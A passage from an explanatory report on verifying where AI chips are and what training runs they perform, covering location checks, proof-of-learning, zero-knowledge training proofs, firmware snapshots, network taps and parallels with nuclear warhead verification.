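Tee and Happel want verifiers to recognise the chip by its physical fingerprint instead, which the computer could not produce. But their test takes about 2.9 seconds, which is long compared with the signal's travel time. An owner who made it 1 per cent faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, would gain 29 milliseconds. In that time, a signal in fibre could travel 2,900 kilometres and back, which is more than the distance of about 2,500 kilometres between Shenzhen and Kuala Lumpur. Alpay and Alpay also combine a fingerprint with network delays, but for the B200 they timed replies from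 an open network port, and another machine at the same address could have sent those replies.

### Location checks in products and in US law

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a program that customers install on their servers to monitor their chips. It collects readings such as temperature, power use and network delay, signs them with a key built into the chip and sends them to Nvidia, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. These companies could then show the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control office, where their chips are.

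TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect sites after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties. The program covers more than 100,000 chips, while Epoch AI estimates Malaysia's imports alone at 275,000.

Nvidia has not given a start date or said how it will check locations during audits, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. The method matters because a signature shows only that nobody has changed a reading since the chip signed it. If the owner's server reported a false network delay, the chip would presumably sign the false figure. A landmark that measures the delay itself avoids this problem. TecnoAndroid also notes that the program can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but its attestation does not cover Hopper.

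CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends a central system of landmark servers, run by a certified third party to avoid conflicts of interest, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Nvidia runs the Fleet Intelligence service itself and also profits from selling the chips. CSET expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their weaknesses have received too little attention. An earlier study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposed combining delay checks with a central chip registry. Without such a list, a regulator would not know which chips should respond to the checks.

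Congress may soon require some form of check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed a House committee 42 to 0 in March 2026. That version did not require built-in tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that key lawmakers had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

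The bill accepts site inspections, sworn statements or signal checks, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), and these options differ greatly in how easily an owner can cheat. A smuggler who lies in a sworn statement faces no penalty unless someone finds out, whereas faking a convincing signal requires a stolen key or a successful simulation. CSET also considers signal checks more robust than inventory tools. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements but never put this in writing.

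US law has also begun to restrict remote access to chips, as well as where they are sent. On 16 November the Commerce Department released an interim rule, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it will give companies based in China, or owned from there, access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. A training run like DeepSeek-V3's, which used 2,048 Hopper chips, would be well above this threshold. The rule weakens one innocent explanation for a Blackwell trace, the unlicensed rental of chips in Malaysia, but it came too late to apply to the training of the six models in which DePue found such traces.

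To enforce the new rule, an inspector has to find out who is using a chip, which a location check doesn't show. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

The same gap remains even if every check on the hardware succeeds. Suppose DeepSeek presented 2,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, each with a valid signature, a matching physical fingerprint and a prompt reply to a nearby landmark. The verifier would know that the chips exist and where they are, and could have them run a calculation. But the chips might have been used for the previous three months to answer customers' questions while Blackwells elsewhere trained V4. To connect the chips to that model, the verifier would need a record of the weights at the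 start and end of each stretch of training, and a way to check that the declared computation turns one into the other.

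## Training records, re-running and cryptographic proof

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a check of this kind in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). The developer hands over its checkpoints and the order in which it used the data. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the declared training up to the next one and compares the results. This adds little work for an honest developer, and the scheme relied on the assumption that a forger would need at least as much computing as the original run. Forged records later passed the tests. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) attributes this failure to the small numerical differences between machines that the verifier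 had to tolerate.

Proof-of-learning only had to stop forgers who use less computation than the original training run. That is enough against a thief, who gains little from a forgery that takes as much computation as training a model. But a government that wants to hide a forbidden run might use several times that much. Choi and colleagues therefore want a test that no forger can fool with any feasible amount of computation.

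### A record that fits only one history

Shavit had already described the task under the name Proof-of-Training-Transcript. The prover presents its training transcript, including the data. The two sides then have to establish, with high probability, that retraining from this transcript would produce the weights being checked and that no other valid transcript could have produced them. In Shavit's plan, these weights come from snapshots that the chips log during training. Choi and colleagues work on a slightly narrower problem, Proof-of-Training-Data, which covers the data but not all the settings.

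Without the condition that no other transcript fits the model, a developer could invent a false training history for it. Most crudely, the developer could claim that the random starting weights happened to equal the finished ones. A verifier couldn't disprove this by re-running the training, because the record would contain no training steps. A subtler method would be to look for a permitted dataset that produces the same weights as the forbidden dataset the developer actually used.

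To prevent this, Choi and colleagues take the choice of seed away from the developer and compute it from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the pieces of training data, and ∘ means writing the codes one after another. The developer chooses only r, a 32-bit number that lets it run several experiments on the same data. Publicly known generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single letter in one document changes the seed, every starting weight and the whole order. A developer that later replaced a forbidden document would therefore have to explain why its checkpoints fit the old order better than the new one. The verifier can recompute the seed from the documents' hash codes without reading the documents.

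The seed rule also stops the developer from choosing starting weights that already lie close to the finished model. Choi and colleagues argue that finding a seed whose weights would train into a chosen model may be prohibitively hard, but they have no proof. Committing to the seed and dataset early adds protection, because a developer that can wait for an accusation has months to try out false histories.

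The rule requires the developer to have its dataset ready before training starts. If data arrive in large portions, the developer can compute a new seed for each portion. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody knows those data in advance.

### Comparing a re-run with the record

Choi and colleagues call the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints a segment. Suppose the record gives the weights W(i−1) at the start of a segment and W(i) at its end, and the verifier's re-run ends at Ŵ(i). The reproduction error is

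e = ‖Ŵ(i) − W(i)‖ / ½(‖Ŵ(i) − W(i−1)‖ + ‖W(i) − W(i−1)‖)

The bars stand for ordinary distance, calculated over all the weights. The numerator is the distance between the two end points, and the denominator is the average distance the weights moved. Dividing by the distance moved lets the verifier apply the same standard to early segments, when the weights move a lot, and to late ones.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, which start a segment at (1.0, 2.0) and end at (1.30, 2.40) in the verifier's re-run. If the record gives the end point as (1.31, 2.40), the two end points are 0.01 apart. The weights moved about 0.5 during the segment, so e is 0.02. If the developer secretly trained on extra data and the record gives (1.40, 2.20), e is 0.47. The verifier accepts a segment if e stays below a tolerance ε in nearly all re-runs. It can find a reasonable ε by training several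 times on the same data and measuring how much the results differ.

Re-running is expensive, so Choi and colleagues first apply cheaper checks to every segment. One is to plot how far the weights moved in each segment and look for outliers. Another relies on the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting a text it has just learned from. For a text d and weights W, they define

M(d, W) = average error on held-out texts − error on d

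The held-out texts are the last in the random order, and the developer does not train on them. In a true record, M should jump for a segment's texts at the checkpoint after that segment. The verifier can check this by running the model on a small sample of texts, without any training.

The verifier can use the same measurements to put an upper limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. The verifier measures the jump in M for the held-out texts and finds the level below which a tenth of them fall. If the developer never trained on a segment, about a tenth of that segment's texts will also fall below that level. If only 2 per cent do, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the segment (0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2). Skipped data matter when a developer exaggerates its training or wants to make room for secret data without changing the total.

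Choi and colleagues tested these checks on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving 18 checkpoints. They also used Pythia, a family of models whose publishers released the exact order of the training data. In the honest records, M was on average highest at the checkpoint right after each segment. This effect was clearer in larger models, across sizes from 70 million to 1 billion weights, but appeared weaker near the end of training.

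The researchers then falsified the GPT-2 records. When they joined two different runs after the ninth checkpoint, the weights jumped abruptly and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the earlier data. They then smoothed over such a jump by adding invented checkpoints halfway between real ones. Error on held-out text looked normal, but the jumps in M were missing, which a verifier could detect from 1 per cent of the data. In a third test they skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the declared data, and a verifier could use the limit on skipped data to tell even small omissions from none.

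Undeclared data were harder to find. The researchers added data to one segment, either 50 per cent more text of the same kind or 5 per cent more of a different kind (program code). Checking M didn't reveal the additions, because the verifier can't test texts it doesn't know about. But the weights moved unusually far in the altered segment, and re-running it exposed the difference.

Running the new checks on 1 per cent of the data takes about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training, not counting re-runs. Choi and colleagues describe the checks as "not provably robust". A developer could still add a modest amount of data in a few segments or slightly alter the weights, and combinations of tricks might defeat checks that catch each trick alone. Srivastava and colleagues say that models may not always show the temporary memory the method depends on. The checks are therefore costly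 tests, and nobody has measured c_F for a forger with a government's resources.

### How many segments to re-run

A verifier that cannot afford to repeat a whole run can re-run k segments chosen at random, after the developer has committed to all the checkpoints. If the developer forged a share f of the segments, each pick misses the forgeries with probability 1 − f. As with the random checks of an AI service's records, the chance of catching at least one is

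P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 1 per cent of the segments forged and 300 re-runs, P is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This assumes that re-running a forged segment always reveals the forgery. The number of re-runs needed does not depend on the length of the training, but the computation each one takes depends on the length of the segment. The table applies this to V4-Flash, which has roughly 420,000 updates and 284 billion weights, assuming two bytes per weight. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

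| Checkpoint saved every | Segments | 300 re-runs as a share of all training | Storage for the checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 420 | 71% | 0.24 petabytes |
| 100 steps | 4,200 | 7% | 2.4 petabytes |
| 10 steps | 42,000 | 0.7% | 24 petabytes |

Frequent checkpoints reduce the verifier's work but require the developer to store more data. Each update also depends on earlier batches, so a re-run has to start with the running averages that summarise them, and storing those averages would take additional space.

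Random re-runs can expose widespread forgery but will probably miss a single false segment. If the developer forged one segment out of 4,200, 300 re-runs would find it only 7 per cent of the time, so a verifier also needs checks that take little compute and can cover every segment. A trillion or so undeclared tokens would have put V4-Pro above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If DeepSeek had packed them all into one segment, the weights would probably have moved suspiciously far there. If it had spread them evenly over the run, they would have added about 3 per cent to every segment. The verifier could then re-run any segment to look for them, but the reproduction error would be small. Choi and colleagues did not test such a small addition of ordinary text, and whether a re-run would detect it depends on how tight a tolerance the hardware allows.

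### Removing the noise

The rounding differences between chips help to identify hardware, but they make re-run training harder to check because the auditor has to accept results that don't match exactly. Srivastava and colleagues found a way to remove these differences even when the developer and the auditor use different kinds of chip. Both sides calculate with more digits than they need and round after each layer. Since the chips disagree only in the last digits, rounding usually removes the disagreement.

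Rounding fails when a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers, and the developer's chip gets 2.4999 where the auditor's gets 2.5001. The developer's value rounds to 2 and the auditor's to 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. But this can cause errors when the developer's value is very close to a whole number. If the developer's chip gets 1.9999 and rounds up to 2, an auditor that gets 2.0001 and also rounds up will arrive at 3. The developer therefore marks such values in the log so that the auditor ignores the direction.

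With this method, training produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip. The researchers trained an image-recognition model with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. At the standard rounding level, the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per training step.

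The size of the log would be a serious problem for a large model. For GPT-2, the log took about 18 megabytes per step, and each step covered 512 tokens. At that rate, a log for V4-Flash's 32 trillion tokens would fill more than a billion gigabytes, even before accounting for V4-Flash's far larger layers. Almost none of the logged values are needed, so better prediction of the critical ones could shrink the log. The researchers have also not yet adapted the method to training spread over many machines.

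Exact agreement makes disputes easy to settle. The developer computes a hash code for each checkpoint, then a code for each pair of codes, and so on until a single code, the root, stands for the whole run. The codes form a Merkle tree. A suspicious auditor repeats the training and builds its own tree. If the roots differ, the two sides compare their codes for each half of the run, then divide the first half-run whose codes differ, and continue until they find the first checkpoint that differs. For 420,000 updates this takes at most 19 rounds. A judge then repeats only the short stretch of training leading to that checkpoint to find out who is wrong.

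Srivastava and colleagues call this approach optimistic, because nobody checks the run unless a client asks an auditor to challenge it. The approach works if at least one of the available auditors is honest. That auditor needs access to the data and weights, and enough chips to repeat the entire run. For a frontier model, few organisations besides the developer's competitors and governments could do this. A verifier could reduce the work by repeating only random segments, whose results would have to match exactly rather than within the tolerance ε.

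If the verifier has the same type of chip as the developer, neither side needs a rounding log, as long as the software adds numbers in the same order every time. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for people who train models on AMD chips, says that repeating a run with the same random seed adds little overhead, but that repeating it bit for bit is slower. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured the slowdown in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a preprint from June 2026, using a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight Nvidia H100s. Training took 1.6 per cent longer with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent longer with texts of 8,192. The slowdown may be greater when developers split individual layers among chips. For large messages between chips in the same server, the repeatable settings the researchers tested reduced communication speed by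 64 to 89 per cent.

Some developers have their own reasons to pay for repeatability. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), a set of technical notes, describes software that DeepSeek wrote for V4. The software gives identical results however it groups the work, which helps engineers find faults. If a regulator required repeatable training, a company that already trains this way would have little extra cost.

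Even when the software is repeatable, chips occasionally flip a bit without anyone noticing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run the size of that for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 series. Suppose the run has 100,000 steps and each error spoils a different one. By the sampling formula, a verifier that repeats 300 random steps would then have a 26 to 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch, even if the developer was honest. The verifier therefore shouldn't reject every record with a mismatch, but excusing isolated errors could let a forger pass off faked steps as hardware faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing forgery from hardware faults as an unsolved problem.

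### Proofs that keep the record secret

Choi and colleagues' protocol requires the developer to disclose its data, weights and code to the verifier, perhaps on an isolated computer that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this disclosure. It is a file that convinces the verifier that a mathematical statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret values behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, credits Sanjam Garg and colleagues with formulating zero-knowledge proofs for training. The statement to be proved is roughly that running a declared training procedure on the data behind one commitment produces the model behind another. The verifier sees the commitments and the proof, but not the weights or data.

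Such proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation at random can be much cheaper than repeating it. Most of the work in training is multiplying tables of numbers, and a shortcut known as Freivalds' algorithm shows the principle. Suppose a developer claims that

A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8), A × B = C = (19 22 / 43 51)

where the slash separates the rows. The last number should be 50. The verifier picks a random pair of numbers, say (1, 2), and multiplies it by B, which gives (17, 23), and then by A, which gives (63, 143). Multiplying C by the same pair should give the same result but gives (63, 145), so the claim is false. For tables with 16,384 rows and columns, this takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than computing C again. A developer that doesn't know the random numbers in advance has almost no chance of passing with a wrong table.

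Proof systems for neural networks combine random checks of this kind with commitments, so that the verifier never sees the tables. Making the proofs is slow, as Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), because each proof has to account for every intermediate value of the calculation as well as the finished weights. In one system, a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model required about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fitted on one chip only because the system handled the layers one at a time. Proofs are also slow because most systems use exact whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, rounded arithmetic.

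*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented a system for proving full training steps and applied it to an image-recognition network with about 10 million weights. Srivastava and colleagues report that proving one step on 16 images took 22 minutes, whereas *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15 minutes. Abbaszadeh and colleagues revised their paper several times in 2024, which may explain the difference. Even at 15 minutes a step, proving 420,000 steps would take 12 years, for a network less than a ten-thousandth the size of V4-Flash.

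Newer systems handle larger models by proving less computation. In LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, the developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA proves one such step in 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives 17 to 31 seconds per step for its own system. Checking a proof is much faster. A laptop verified the proof for one step in 7.6 milliseconds and a combined proof for 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds. A bank or a small regulator could therefore check a proof even if only the developer had the computing power to produce it.

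Liang and colleagues test the finished model rather than the training process. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Because the auditor chooses last, the developer can't prepare the model for the test. The main parts of such a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long the training had lasted. The proof could support a claim about what a model can do, but not about who trained it, since a developer that had copied another company's weights could produce an equally valid proof.

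### A proposal for frontier models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving a training run would require about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. At that rate, a cluster that trained a model in 60 days would need about 82,000 years to prove the run. Their own proposal avoids most of this computing by proving only what an auditor asks about.

Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to its dataset, its starting weights and a description of one training step. During training, the chips compute hash codes for six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The auditor later picks a step at random. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and proves that the values agree with the published codes and with the declared procedure. For each table of results, the proof covers only 4,605 randomly chosen entries. If 1 per cent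 of the entries in a table are wrong, the proof misses them all with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

The checker also imitates the rounded arithmetic that AI chips perform, where earlier systems used whole numbers instead. It can't use Freivalds' shortcut, because rounding makes the two sides of the comparison differ even when the developer is honest, so it uses the random entries instead.

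Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one complete training step for a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. Their figures imply that proving every step would take about 174 years on the same chips. For a run of 100,000 steps, they suggest 10 full proofs, 10,000 small challenges at about $12 each, and several hundred challenges of intermediate size. If the developer had forged 1 per cent of the steps, the 10 full proofs would have less than a 10 per cent chance of detecting it, so most of the protection has to come from the small challenges. All the challenges would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 per cent of a $100 million training budget. Making the training repeatable and computing the hash codes would add 2 to 10 per cent.

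Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, around the middle of 2029. They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years. The 36 months are better read as a target than as a forecast, because only the cost of repeatable training rests on measurements and the proposal depends on 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in a chip's own arithmetic, which nobody has done for a language model with even a million weights. They say that a negative result would force them to redesign the protocol.

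The first version would also not cover the models in the present dispute. It applies only to models that use all their weights for every token, which V4-Pro does not. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres, which Moonshot reportedly used for Kimi K3. The researchers regard these as extensions of the same design, but each has unsolved problems.

### Correct arithmetic on unknown machines

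A zero-knowledge proof cannot be faked, provided that the cryptography holds and that programmers have translated the training procedure correctly into mathematics. But it does not show which chips did the training. If DeepSeek proved every step of V4-Flash's training, the proof would be equally valid whether the model was trained on Blackwells in Inner Mongolia or in Malaysia. A proof that follows one chip's exact rounding is slightly more informative, because it shows that the numbers fit that type of chip. However, Cankaya's program shows that other hardware can imitate the rounding with extra computation.

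The date of the training is also uncertain. A commitment published on 1 March shows that the file existed by then, but the developer may have finished training in January and published the codes for its checkpoints one by one, at a believable pace. The verifier can set an earliest date by contributing something unpredictable. For example, it could choose the number r in the seed formula and announce it on the first day, so that nobody could have known the starting weights before then. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the auditor choose random items from the committed dataset, and the developer must then perform a first training step on them and prove that it did so. Either method, combined with regular commitments to checkpoints, would confine the declared run to a known period, but would not show which building it took place in.

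A full proof from the seed onwards rules out undeclared training of the same weights, because every update has to follow from the one before, but it cannot rule out a second model. A developer could spend most of its computing power on a secret model, have it write training texts, and then truthfully prove that it trained a smaller model on those texts. The commitment to the data would establish which texts were used, but not where they came from.

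Moreover, all the commitments come from the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the developer could fabricate a consistent set for computations that its declared machines never performed, so they want an auditor's device to record the traffic between the servers during training.

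## Evidence recorded outside the developer's control

Even a perfect record of one run leaves out whatever else the developer did with the same chips. To find what is missing, the verifier needs evidence that was collected while the chips were working and that the developer did not write. Researchers have proposed collecting it inside the chips and on the cables that connect them to the outside world.

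### Snapshots taken inside the chip

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a portion of the current weights, called a shard. If 256 chips shared V4-Flash's 284 billion weights evenly, each would hold about 1.1 billion. Shavit wants each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, to copy its shard occasionally, at random times, and store a hash code of the copy. If the chip's owner could predict those times, they could load innocent weights just before each snapshot.

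Suppose one of these chips takes a snapshot on the 17th day of a run. The firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies the shard to the developer's storage and computes the shard's hash code. It keeps the hash code in a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can change.

A few weeks later, an inspector picks this chip at random from a list of the developer's chips. The inspector checks the chip's serial number against the list, partly to confirm that the developer has not secretly resold it, then reads the stored code and looks for signs of tampering. A developer that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre can send the server to a neutral site instead. Either way, the developer must then provide the shard that matches the code and commitments to a training transcript that explains how the shard was produced.

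The two sides open the transcript on a small group of chips that both trust and that are cut off from outside networks. They check the files against the commitments, re-run some segments, and confirm that the declared run produces weights that contain the shard. Software on the same machines can then add up the operations the run used and compare the total with the legal limit. The inspector learns whether the run passed but doesn't see the data or the weights. Shavit would treat a developer's refusal to take part as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

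A snapshot ties a particular chip to a particular model, which neither a location check nor a proof of correct arithmetic can do. To hide the run, the developer would need a false transcript that ends in exactly the shard in the snapshot. Shavit suggests having the firmware log an early commitment to the data and settings to make this harder. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. A forger would have to match only one shard and could invent the rest of the model. Shavit expects this to be about as hard as forging a record for the whole model, but has no proof.

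The inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a run used a share q of them, and each chip takes f snapshots a day on average, then a randomly chosen chip will expose the run after T days with probability

q · (1 − e^(−fT))

At full speed, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the estimate for V4-Pro, would occupy about 3,800 H100s for 30 days. If the developer owns 100,000 H100s and each takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a randomly chosen chip exposes the run with probability 0.036. About 63 inspections a month would then give a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, which is close to the 771 a year in Shavit's own table. For a worldwide stock of 10 million faster chips, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year, which would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. These figures hold only for runs of at least twice the legal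 limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation.

The firmware is the weakest part of the plan. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the physical damage. The verifier may also suspect the chipmaker, which writes the firmware, of colluding with the developer. Firmware also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer allows the verifier to monitor. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

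### A recorder on the cables

A verifier that cannot change the chips can still record what enters and leaves the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a network tap for this purpose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The device sits on every cable between the data centre's computers and the outside world, usually at a point where the data centre has already decrypted incoming messages. It computes a hash code for each group of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and sends the verifier only the codes. The developer must keep the traffic itself for as long as the agreement requires.

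An appendix to the April version of Cankaya and colleagues' paper gives an example with 150 packets per code. A model answers one request with 120 tokens and the next with 70, with each token sent in its own packet. The first code covers the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier asks about this code, the developer gives both requests and their answers to a secure facility, which runs the model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and computes their code. A match with the original code shows that the data centre sent out exactly this traffic and that the declared model produces it. After enough matches, the verifier can conclude that the chips had little time for anything else.

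The group of packets covered by each code must be large enough. If each code covered a single token, the verifier could compute the codes for all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical vocabulary and read the answers by matching codes. Covering 100 packets with each code prevents this.

A developer could also smuggle out the results of a secret computation inside permitted traffic. It might hide a message in the intervals between packets, or in fields such as port numbers, which the codes don't cover. The device therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields. Some fields need random values for security, and whoever chose the values could hide a message in them. So each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them into a value that neither side could have controlled.

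Cankaya and colleagues have measured only the speed of a software simulation. The other figures in the table are their estimates.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Speed of the simulation | About 39 megabits a second |
| Outgoing traffic of a cluster with 100,000 Hopper chips | About 40 gigabytes (320,000 megabits) a second |
| Traffic that the developer would store in a year | 1,260 petabytes |
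| Hard drives for this traffic | €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre |
| Work to build a demonstration device | A small team of engineers for a few months |

The simulation would have to run about 8,000 times faster to keep up with such a cluster. It was written in Python, a slow programming language. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and four such units could in principle handle the load. The storage estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token travels in its own 200-byte message.

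The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If the facility tolerates small rounding differences when it re-runs the model, the developer can choose between slightly different answers to encode about 0.1 bits of secret information per token. With 200,000 chips at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to secretly send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Requiring the re-run to reproduce the answers exactly would remove most of this leak, and Cankaya has shown that exact repetition is possible for much inference software.

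The design leaves others to re-run the computations, decide which are lawful, and guard against any other connection leaving the building. It also doesn't cover chips outside the building. Within the building, the device makes it harder to export the results of a secret computation but does not stop the computation.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, deals mainly with models that answer customers. For a training run, the most interesting outgoing traffic would be the finished weights. If taps on a building's network connections recorded the weights leaving, and the developer could show that they had never come in, then the chips inside must have produced them, which would tie the model to that building. Random checks would probably miss a single imported file, so the verifier would have to examine every large incoming transfer.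 To check the training itself, Cankaya would either put a whole training cluster behind the taps or tap the much faster links between its servers, where the taps could probably record only random samples.

### An instrument that both sides suspect

Each side has reason to distrust a recorder built by the other. Arms-control researchers met this problem when they looked for ways to confirm that an object a country offers for dismantling is a real nuclear warhead. An instrument can measure the object's radiation, but the measurement would reveal secrets of the design. The host country could supply an instrument altered to accept a dummy, and the inspector could supply one that secretly stores or transmits what it measures.

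Both sides therefore check the instrument. The inspector authenticates it by establishing that it measures correctly and reports the true result, and the host certifies it by establishing that it is safe to use and cannot reveal secrets. The two checks interfere with each other because whichever side last had the instrument to itself could have changed it.

Random selection among identical copies reduces this problem. Suppose the host delivers ten instruments, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes four others home to dismantle. A host that altered two of the ten would succeed only if the inspector used one of them and left the other behind. The probability of that is 2/10 × 5/9, or 11 per cent, and altering more or fewer copies would not raise it. With a new batch at each of three visits, the host's chance of deceiving the inspector every time would be about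 0.1 per cent. If the inspector supplies the instruments, the host can choose copies to dismantle in the same way. The instrument that measured the warhead stays with the host, since it may contain secrets.

Engineers have also built instruments that show only a verdict. Cankaya mentions CIVET, which analyses radiation data with jointly developed software on simple, inspectable hardware, and TRIS, which uses custom hardware for a single comparison. Both sides must still trust the electronics between the detector and the verdict.

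In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that never records the secret. The inspector sends neutrons through the object, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each position. Beforehand, out of the inspector's sight, the host loads each detector with a starting count, so that a real warhead would bring it to an agreed total N:

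reading = (N − n) + m

Here n is the count from a real warhead at that position, and m is the count from the inspected object. If the two are equal, the detector shows N, apart from random variation, and the inspector learns nothing about n. Suppose N is 1,000 and a real warhead lets 600 neutrons through, so the host loads 400 counts into the detector beforehand. A dummy that lets 900 through produces a reading of 1,300. The standard deviation is about √1,000, or 32, so this reading is more than nine standard deviations above N.

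A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit the dummy. The test therefore includes a second object that the inspector has good reason to think is real, such as a warhead picked at random from a deployed missile. The host prepares one set of detectors for each object, and the inspector then decides which set to use on which object. A set tailored to the dummy has an even chance of being used on the real warhead and giving a wrong reading. After five rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is about 3 per cent. Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations and suggested using detectors that register neutrons as bubbles, which leaves no electronics to tamper with.

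In AI training, too, a verifier can make its random choices after the developer has committed itself, limit the output to a verdict, and pick recorders at random from identical copies. The preloaded detectors do not carry over, because they need a genuine warhead for comparison and a measurement so simple that no computer has to process it. Every training run is different, and checking one takes a great deal of computing. A recorder in a data centre must also work for months, much longer than a warhead inspection lasts. The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier have the same aim as the neutron test but rely on mathematics instead of physics.

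### Computers that check one another

Arms-control researchers spent about three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust. According to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The working draft therefore has each side use its own computers, so that both need to trust only a few optical parts. The most important is a splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused so that light from one continues into both. An inspector can examine it under a microscope.

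The splitter lets the verifier use a network tap that it built itself. The tap sends its hash codes along a fibre, and the splitter gives the developer a copy. The developer also computes the codes from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else. The tap might still hide a message in the timing or colour of the light. To prevent this, the developer's equipment receives the signal and sends it on as fresh light, on its own schedule. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the developer passed on the codes unchanged.

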